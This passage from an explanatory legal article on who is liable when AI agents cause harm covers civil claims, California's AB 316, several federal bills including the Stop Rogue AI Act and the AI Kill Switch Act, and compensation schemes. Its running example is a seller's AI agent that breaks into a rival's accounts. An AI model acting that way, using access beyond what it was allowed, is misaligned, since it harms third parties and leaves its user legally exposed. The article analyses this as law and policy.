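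Krook discusses a related proposal to group a user's agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation", which would be tied to an identifiable person and able to hold money. A court could fine it or make it bankrupt. The proposal would make it easier to find who was behind an agent, but a fine would do little to deter a user who had put only a few pounds into the corporation.

### Lawsuits and regulation

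Gervais and Nay think civil liability or regulation will often suit harm caused by AI better than criminal law. In a civil claim, the rival could recover its losses without proving that the seller had a guilty mind.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still rely on other defences and present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The seller in the shop case could not answer the rival's claim with "the agent did it by itself", but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a break-in. AB 316 does not apply to prosecutions, and does not make users liable for everything their agents do.

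Two federal proposals would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims when they cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. That could matter to the rival, who never bought or used the agent.

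A defendant who loses a claim, such as a person who sells handmade lamps, may be unable to pay the victim. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds, which would pay victims without proof of fault. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts are concerned existing American law may not cover rogue agents.

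Regulation can apply before anybody is hurt. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such standards could also give courts a clearer idea of what a careful user does. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI to be able to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious incidents. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. These duties would fall on those companies, not on the seller.

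Compensation and better safeguards seem enough when a seller suspected nothing, and a conviction would achieve little and be unjust. These remedies are less satisfactory when a seller knows that the agent breaks into accounts but keeps running it because the extra sales are worth more than any likely damages. If that seller faces only civil claims, they can treat compensating the victims as a business expense.
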